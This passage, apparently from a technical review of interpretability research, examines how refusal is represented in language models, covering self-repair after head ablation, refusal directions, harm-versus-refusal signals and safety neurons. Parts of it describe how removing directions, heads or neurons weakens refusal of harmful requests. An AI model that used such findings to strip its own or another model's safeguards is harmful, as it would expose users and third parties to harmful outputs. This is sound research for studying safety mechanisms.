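In both cases, ablating the head lowers the score by 3 and self-repair is 7. This small loss is a fair measure of how much refusal depended on the head if the other component is an eraser, but it is misleading if the other component is a backup, because refusal then depends on both components and the experiment removed only one. Removing both together, called co-ablation, distinguishes the two cases.

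### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair comes from the normalization step before the model converts the residual stream into logits, and involves no change in any head or MLP. This step, called LayerNorm or, in a simpler version, RMSNorm, divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

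Suppose a token's logit is 12 and the ablated head supplied 2 of it. The other components still supply 10. If the divisor falls enough to make every remaining contribution 5% larger, the new logit is 10 × 1.05 = 10.5. The logit has fallen by 1.5 instead of 2, so self-repair is 0.5. Rushing and Nanda write this as a formula, where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

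With these numbers, 0.05 × 12 + 1.05 × (−2) = −1.5. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and the tokens on which the head contributes most. They treat this as a rough indication because the fraction is hard to measure.

How often the divisor fell depended on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, it fell on about 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been helping to predict it. Only rescaling could have caused this, because no other head or MLP came after that head.

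The final rescaling is a poor explanation for a null result on refusal. Apart from constants that some models add, it multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If ablation leaves "I" at 10 and "Sure" at 11, a 5% increase makes them 10.5 and 11.55, and "Sure" still has the higher logit. But models also rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, and changes in that rescaling can alter what the layers compute.

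### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A backup that contributes nothing while the main heads are working looks exactly like an irrelevant head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this for any score that uses only a head's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model. Its solution is to measure every candidate head twice:

score = effect of ablating the head after removing the main heads − effect of ablating it in the intact model

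The search scores each remaining head by its importance after the main heads are removed, minus its original importance. Apart from that subtraction, it resembles the search that distinguished networks A, B and C. It takes two runs per candidate head, plus two shared runs. Removing 20 heads from a model with 1,024 leaves 1,004 candidates, so the search would take 2,010 runs over the set of requests, compared with about half a million to test every pair.

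For the main experiment, the researchers returned to GPT-2 small and the name-prediction task. They zeroed the three main name mover heads and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

| Heads | Intact model | After zeroing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
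| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin for the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The removed heads had contributed 2.52 to the model's margin, but removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28. The backup heads made up 1.11 of the difference. The other heads made up 1.17 by switching from opposing the right name to supporting it. That group includes heads known to push against the right name, so part of the repair may be an eraser effect.

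Co-ablation showed that the backups also contributed to the margin. Zeroing the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30, but zeroing all 11 heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from summing the effects of ablating each head separately. Random sets of the same size showed no such excess. About half the margin remained after all 11 heads were zeroed, so these heads do not account for all of it.

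The method used no information about which heads were the backups, yet it ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them in the intact model gave 60%. Only four of the eight known backups were in the method's top eight.

The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not just to the disturbance caused by removing any three heads. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in their depth in the network, the damage their removal did and how far it shifted the model's output. Removing these sets first gave an average of only about 40%.

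Rescaling does not explain the result either. When the researchers froze normalisation by reusing the intact model's divisors, the figure rose from 94% to 98%. The known backups kept about 81% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads went from about zero to negative. In another test, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs to stop them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average (standard deviation 0.37), so this comparison is less decisive than the others.

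The main difficulty in applying the method to refusal is choosing which heads to remove first. Starting from one of the three name movers worked as well as starting from all three, but adding four irrelevant heads to the three reduced the figure to 74%. Starting from a list of 20 "safety heads" that are mostly irrelevant to refusal could prevent the method from finding any backups.

The evidence outside this one circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads the method selected damaged the copying of repeated text more than removing random heads did. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the heads with the largest effects in the intact model did even more damage.

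### Every replacement value as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition without switching anything on. On this account, how much repair a researcher sees depends on the replacement value, because different values remove different amounts of signal.

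They put all replacement values on one scale. For two matched prompts that call for opposite answers, +1 is the component's own value, −1 is its value on the other prompt, and 0 is the midpoint:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint) / (own value − midpoint)

In the earlier example, a head adds 103 for harmful requests and 97 for harmless ones, so the midpoint is 100. For a harmful request, the usual replacements give these doses:

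| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | +1 |
| Mean over a balanced set | 100 | 0 |
| Resample from another harmful request | 103 | +1 |
| Resample from a harmless request | 97 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −33 |

Resampling from a balanced set therefore has an even chance of changing nothing or reversing the signal. Zeroing this head shifts its output far past the point of reversal. The example has an unusually large constant, but Ahmad and colleagues note that components specialised for a task rarely have a midpoint of zero. Mean ablation can also give extreme doses when the two prompts produce similar values, and the dose reached 5.1 in their data.

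They then propose that a later component responds to the dose in a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. If its baseline is 1 and its slope is −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compared the intact model with only one ablation would see the component switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might reasonably call it a backup. Testing more doses would show that its contribution changes linearly with the dose throughout.

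To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They varied the dose to those neurons and measured 81 later units, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of these units, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at the half doses fairly well. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked.

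Most of the tested units were therefore already responding to the signal before anyone removed it. But the linear relationship holds only between −1 and +1. Below −1 the responses flatten, and zero ablation can easily fall in that range, so the theory is least certain for the replacement that Srivastava and Panda used.

There is separate evidence that components often oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written to the residual stream. The reversal grew with the size of the previous layer's output, so removing part of a layer in these models should also reduce the next layer's correction. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup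 name movers.

### Testing the dose theory on the backup heads

Zeroing does not create the backups, although the choice of replacement value may affect how strongly they respond. If the backups were an artefact of zeroing, a search using other replacement values should find different heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search with mean ablation, resampling and random values with a matching average and spread, and the 94% figure rose to between 96% and 97%.

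That still leaves open whether the backups switch on or respond in proportion. On this question, the same paper provides some support for Ahmad and colleagues. Its researchers weakened the name movers in steps and measured how much extra damage ablating a backup then caused.

| Name movers weakened by | Extra fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
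| 100% | 0.104 |

This is almost a straight line, whereas a single switch would stay flat and then jump. But these are averages over eight heads and many sentences, and many switches that flip at different points can also average out to a line. Curves for individual heads on individual sentences would better distinguish a gradual response from a set of switches. Either way, the backups were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57.

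In their own test of the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose to two of the three name movers and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven acted as counterweights. A head known for suppressing the model's preferred answer had by far the largest slope, −0.89. The backups that followed the rule had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. This fits the table of contributions, in which heads outside the backup group supplied about half of the repair.

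One backup, head 6 of layer 10 (counting from zero), is harder for the theory to explain. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing the name movers tripled this head's direct contribution from 0.07 to 0.21, but in Ahmad and colleagues' test its slope was −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. They had said that their theory would be refuted by a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model but becomes active after ablation, and this head looks like a candidate.

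The conflict may come from the methods. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one name with another, so the name movers still wrote something about a name, whereas zeroing them removed everything they wrote. A head that responds to whether any name has been written would react only to zeroing. Rushing and Nanda speculate that models may work this way, with the first capable head doing a task and later heads doing it only if it still needs doing, but they note that some kinds of head do not seem to have backups. The two papers also measured contributions differently, and when Ahmad and colleagues calculated them another way, all ten heads followed the rule.

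The dose theory therefore explains a good deal of apparent self-repair, but backups still matter. A component that was responding all along can still sustain the behaviour once the main heads are gone, as the joint ablation of all 11 heads showed. The theory does undermine the inference from "other components changed after the ablation" to "other components took over".

### Which kinds of brain compensation have a counterpart

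Relearning cannot explain a null ablation result, because the model's weights are fixed. The self-repair described so far happens within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. When the researcher restores the ablated head, the model computes exactly what it did before.

| In brains | Closest counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|
| A parallel route already running, as in the two routes for eye movements | Backup heads that already contribute in the intact model |
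| A dormant route brought into use, as in mice without visual cortex | A head that contributes only after another is lost; the evidence is disputed |
| Release from inhibition, as in Sprague's cats | Erasers and counterweights |
| Readjustment after lost input, as in songbirds without Nif | Rescaling by LayerNorm |
| Relearning through practice | None while the weights are fixed |

Transformers resemble the songbirds least in readjustment, which was gradual and lasting in the birds. LayerNorm applies the same fixed calculation to every token, so it can strengthen the signals that remain after a component is removed, but it cannot adjust to the loss over time.

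Models can also recover during an answer, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. An ablated model might begin with "Sure" but decline a sentence later, because the request and its own opening words lead it back to refusing. A phrase search over the whole answer would probably count this as a refusal, even though the ablation had changed the first token. This resembles the songbirds that recover by hearing themselves sing, but the model's weights do not change, so the recovery does not carry over to its next answer. Recording both the first token's logits and the full answer would separate this kind of recovery from repair within a forward pass.

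It is unclear why transformers self-repair, since they never lose attention heads in ordinary use. Wang's group suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. McGrath's group speculates that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that still work without them. Rushing and Nanda think some self-repair may be a side effect of putting models into states that never occurred in training.

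### Self-repair in refusal

None of these studies measured how much of a lost refusal signal other components restore after heads are ablated. Neither Srivastava and Panda nor *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reported how later components responded. Yin, Leong and colleagues, citing Rushing and Nanda, say that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve in reasoning models, but they do not quantify it. Ahmad and colleagues list refusal among the behaviours their theory might apply to, but say they have no evidence that it does.

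When Frank ablated a head in Qwen3-8B, most of the later heads tested weakened instead of compensating, though other components could have compensated.

Refusal may well involve self-repair, since self-repair appears in many models and tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues' four models include close relatives of the three that Srivastava and Panda ablated. There is also evidence that developers can strengthen self-repair. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites work in which models trained under random ablation of an internal refusal signal learned to rebuild refusal. But developers trained those models for this purpose, and no one has measured whether the models in the null experiments compensated for their missing heads or had never needed them.

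## Refusal measured as a signal instead of as a set of heads

To measure self-repair in refusal, researchers would need to track a signal, such as the refusal score in the toy models. With that signal, they could also look for refusal in what the heads write to the residual stream, instead of trying to identify which heads produce it.

### Ten heads and one direction

A direction in the residual stream is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the stream. To find how much of a direction the stream contains, a researcher multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products.

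Suppose ten heads each add 1 along the same refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. The heads also write along a second direction, which represents the topic of the request. Heads 1, 2 and 3 add 3, −2 and 4 along it, and the other seven add a total of 1.

| What the researcher removes | Refusal total | Topic total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | Refuses |
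| Head 1 | 9 | 3 | Refuses |
| Heads 1, 2 and 3 | 7 | 1 | Refuses |
| Whatever all ten heads write along the refusal direction | 0 | 6 | Complies |

Ablating any single head has little effect on refusal, but ablating the direction removes it. Refusal is therefore distributed across heads but represented by a single direction. It could also be concentrated in one head and spread over several directions, if that head wrote along one direction for requests about weapons and another for requests about fraud.

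Finding a single direction is uninformative in two cases, because one always exists. For any one request, the heads' outputs add up to one vector, which has a direction. Leaving aside rescaling, the difference between the logits of "I" and "Sure" is also always proportional to the final residual stream's component along one fixed direction. A refusal direction is therefore informative only if it works for many requests and well before the last layer.

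Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depended largely on one direction in each of the 13 open chat models they tested. Later work has complicated this result by finding more directions and by separating the judgement of harm from the decision to refuse.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that control refusal but have little effect on harmless requests, and found cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative coefficients, so if *a* and *b* are the basic directions, 3*a* + *b* is in the cone but 3*a* − *b* is not. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones with up to five basic directions, and larger Qwen models supported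 more basic directions than smaller ones.

The basic directions are at right angles to each other, but this alone does not show that they are separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the activations in later layers often contained less of another direction at right angles to it, because those layers mix the two. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the amount of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them together weakened refusal further, which suggests that their contributions are partly separate.

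An optimiser can find directions that change a model's behaviour but the model rarely uses. As a partial check, the researchers showed that changing the text of a request could alter how strongly one of their directions was present. They also acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how much the directions could differ.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the model's activations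 had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together.

The 11 directions could differ and still have similar effects if they share a component. Suppose each direction combines a shared core with an equally strong part of its own, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. The similarity between any two directions is then 0.5, and adding any one of them adds a good deal of the core. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the activations into simpler features. Many features were common to several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one kind and affected how the model worded its refusal. However, the reported effects were close to their maximum, which would have hidden some differences between the directions.

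With the direction for safety refusals removed, the model rarely refused on safety grounds, but it still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. These results suggest that refusal has several controls, although someone who only added directions might conclude that it has one.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the standard formatting that follows it. Activations were grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model refused it at the second. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled answered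 harmless requests at the end of the formatting. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm direction and the refusal direction. *LLM-VA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, likewise describes the directions for judging safety and deciding to answer as nearly orthogonal. Angles alone are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, as the cones showed, and they can also depend on which requests are used to measure them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* retracts Alex Kwon's earlier conclusion, based on a similarity of about 0.1, that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The low value came largely from harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process, that the model refused by mistake.

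Kwon then varied the harmfulness and wording of requests separately. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of those that did not. Refusal in this model depends mainly on whether a request is harmful and less on whether it sounds alarming.

Zhao and colleagues have better evidence than the angle. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the models answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so this direction does more than push the model towards refusing. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

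The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a typical word of refusal. In the researchers' slides, adding the refusal direction also changed the answer about a bomb from "Certainly" to "No". The researchers told a reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the same work, that the refusal direction seems to produce words of refusal directly, which may not be the same as declining to answer.

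Adding the harm direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. It therefore affects both judgement and refusal, while the refusal direction seems to affect only the reply. One would expect this if the judgement of harm is an input to the decision to refuse, though it is not a double dissociation. Developers can try to strengthen that link through training. Microsoft's *HARC*, for example, couples the two directions to make a model harder to manipulate.

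Counting refusals after head ablation measures only the last step, whether the model refuses. Zeroing 20 heads could weaken the model's judgement of harm without changing the count, as long as enough of the signal remained to trigger a refusal.

### Decodable and causally used

Researchers often look for a signal with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Kwon trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probes reached at least 0.990 in all four small models in the main comparison.

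A score this high shows that information about harm can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this information to refuse. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports that harm was at least as easy to detect in base models, before any safety training, as in the trained versions. It also remained detectable in versions that researchers had modified to remove refusal. The models all came from the Qwen family, so the result may not generalize, but it shows that harm can be fully decodable in a model that seldom refuses.

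To test whether a model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes. Kwon did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B under conditions in which it answered nearly all harmful requests. Adding the harm direction to the activations during the answer restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size, a difference of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). Results for the random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one restored more refusals than the harm direction did. The average difference is still clear evidence that the harm signal can influence refusal, but the signal is only part of what determines the decision.

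Kwon also looked for the decision to refuse by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The table gives the AUC for predicting the outcome from the activations, using either the direction between the two groups' averages or a full probe.

| Model | Requests refused and answered | Direction between averages | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 and 22 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
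| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41 and 29 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 and 33 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 and 18 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 27 and 23 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Kwon concludes that a single direction captures the decision to refuse in SmolLM2 but not in the Qwen models. SmolLM2 normally refuses only 63% of harmful requests, and Kwon suggests that weaker refusal may need a simpler representation, though nobody has tested this.

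The conclusion about the Qwen models is stronger than the table supports. A full probe of this kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, so it also measures the amount of a single direction. The table shows that the direction between the averages is a poor choice in the Qwen models, but another single direction could still work. Kwon also found that adding the direction between the averages did almost nothing to restore refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that result doesn't rule out other directions either.

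A better test would remove the probe's direction from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still predicted the decision to refuse, the information must lie along more than one direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports this test for harm rather than refusal. The average AUC fell to about 0.60 with one way of extracting the activations and to 0.78 with another. The extraction method therefore affected how concentrated harm appeared to be, and the researchers caution that the recovered direction is not necessarily the feature the model uses in its computation.

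### MLP neurons

Head ablation leaves the neurons inside the MLPs untouched. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied the activity of about 20,000 neurons from safety-trained models into less safe versions of the same models. Copying these neurons, roughly 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety improvement. Copying random neurons from the same layers had no such effect. However, the researchers applied the safety training only to the MLPs, so this experiment could not show whether heads would normally carry part of the change.

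Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, compared the two kinds of component directly by copying some of a safety-trained model's weights into a matching model without that training. They tested the resulting models on 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original matching model answered.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Requests refused out of 100 |
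|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 |
| MLPs, best group of four layers | 13 |
| MLPs, six of the seven groups | 64 |

The MLP weights clearly transferred more refusal than the attention weights did. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that Llama-2 stayed almost as safe when they replaced its attention weights with those of its base model. MLPs in models like these contain several times as many weights as attention, which may explain part of the difference. No set of MLP weights in this test produced more than 64 refusals, so attention weights or other parts of the trained model probably matter too.

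Most of the transferable refusal is in the MLPs, but it is spread across layers, since the best four layers transferred only 13 refusals. The groups also interact, since adding the seventh group to the other six slightly reduced the number of refusals. The same thing happened in several smaller tests.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models that accept both text and images for neurons that contribute to refusing harmful text. They used "neuron" broadly, to mean any single number in certain MLP and attention outputs. They found 48 to 130 of these neurons in each model, mostly in the middle-layer MLPs. Ablating them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection. In some models, the ablation mainly removed the stock phrases of refusal and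 left many of the decisions unchanged.

Li and colleagues searched for neurons in three rounds, leaving those from earlier rounds ablated. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, and they describe the neurons found later as backups. Some may be, but each round tested a limited number of candidates, so later rounds may also have found neurons that the first did not test.

For harmful images, the same search found between zero and nine neurons per model, and their effects did not reliably carry over to new images. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing 50 directions lowered refusal of harmful images by 53 points, compared with 25 for random directions. For text, removing five directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. From this, Li and colleagues infer that text refusal is concentrated in about five directions. But ablating 105 neurons in the same model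 lowered text refusal by 21 points, as measured by a different scorer, so the five directions may have missed most of the mechanism.

### Naming the unit

"Is refusal localised or distributed?" has no answer until someone names the unit. One way to see this is to calculate an effective number of contributors, here for contributions that are all positive:

effective number = (sum of the contributions)² / sum of the squared contributions

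In the example with ten heads, each head contributes 1, so the effective number of heads is 10² / 10 = 10. If five of the heads are in one layer and five in another, each layer contributes 5, and the effective number of layers is 10² / 50 = 2. In the same network, the refusal direction contributes all 10, so the effective number of directions is 10² / 10² = 1.

The unit still has to be meaningful. Any function is localised if the unit is the whole model, and a researcher who fits a direction to the data will often find one that seems to capture the function. A claim that refusal is compact is more convincing if the researcher chose the kind of unit in advance, compared the selected units with random ones of the same kind, and tested them on new requests.

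Brain researchers met the same problem. Lashley's rats lost a light-dark habit after damage to the visual cortex, so the habit depended on that area, but it seemed to be spread across the tissue within it. Engram researchers later studied cells selected by their activity instead of pieces of tissue. Brain researchers also had to distinguish information that can be decoded from neural activity from information the brain causally uses. Activity in area LIP followed a monkey's decisions much more closely than the brief effect of silencing the area would suggest.

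Removing a direction from a model is difficult to compare with a lesion, because it removes one pattern of activity across thousands of numbers and leaves those numbers free to represent other things. A surgical lesion destroys cells and a drug such as muscimol silences them, so both remove every pattern those cells take part in.
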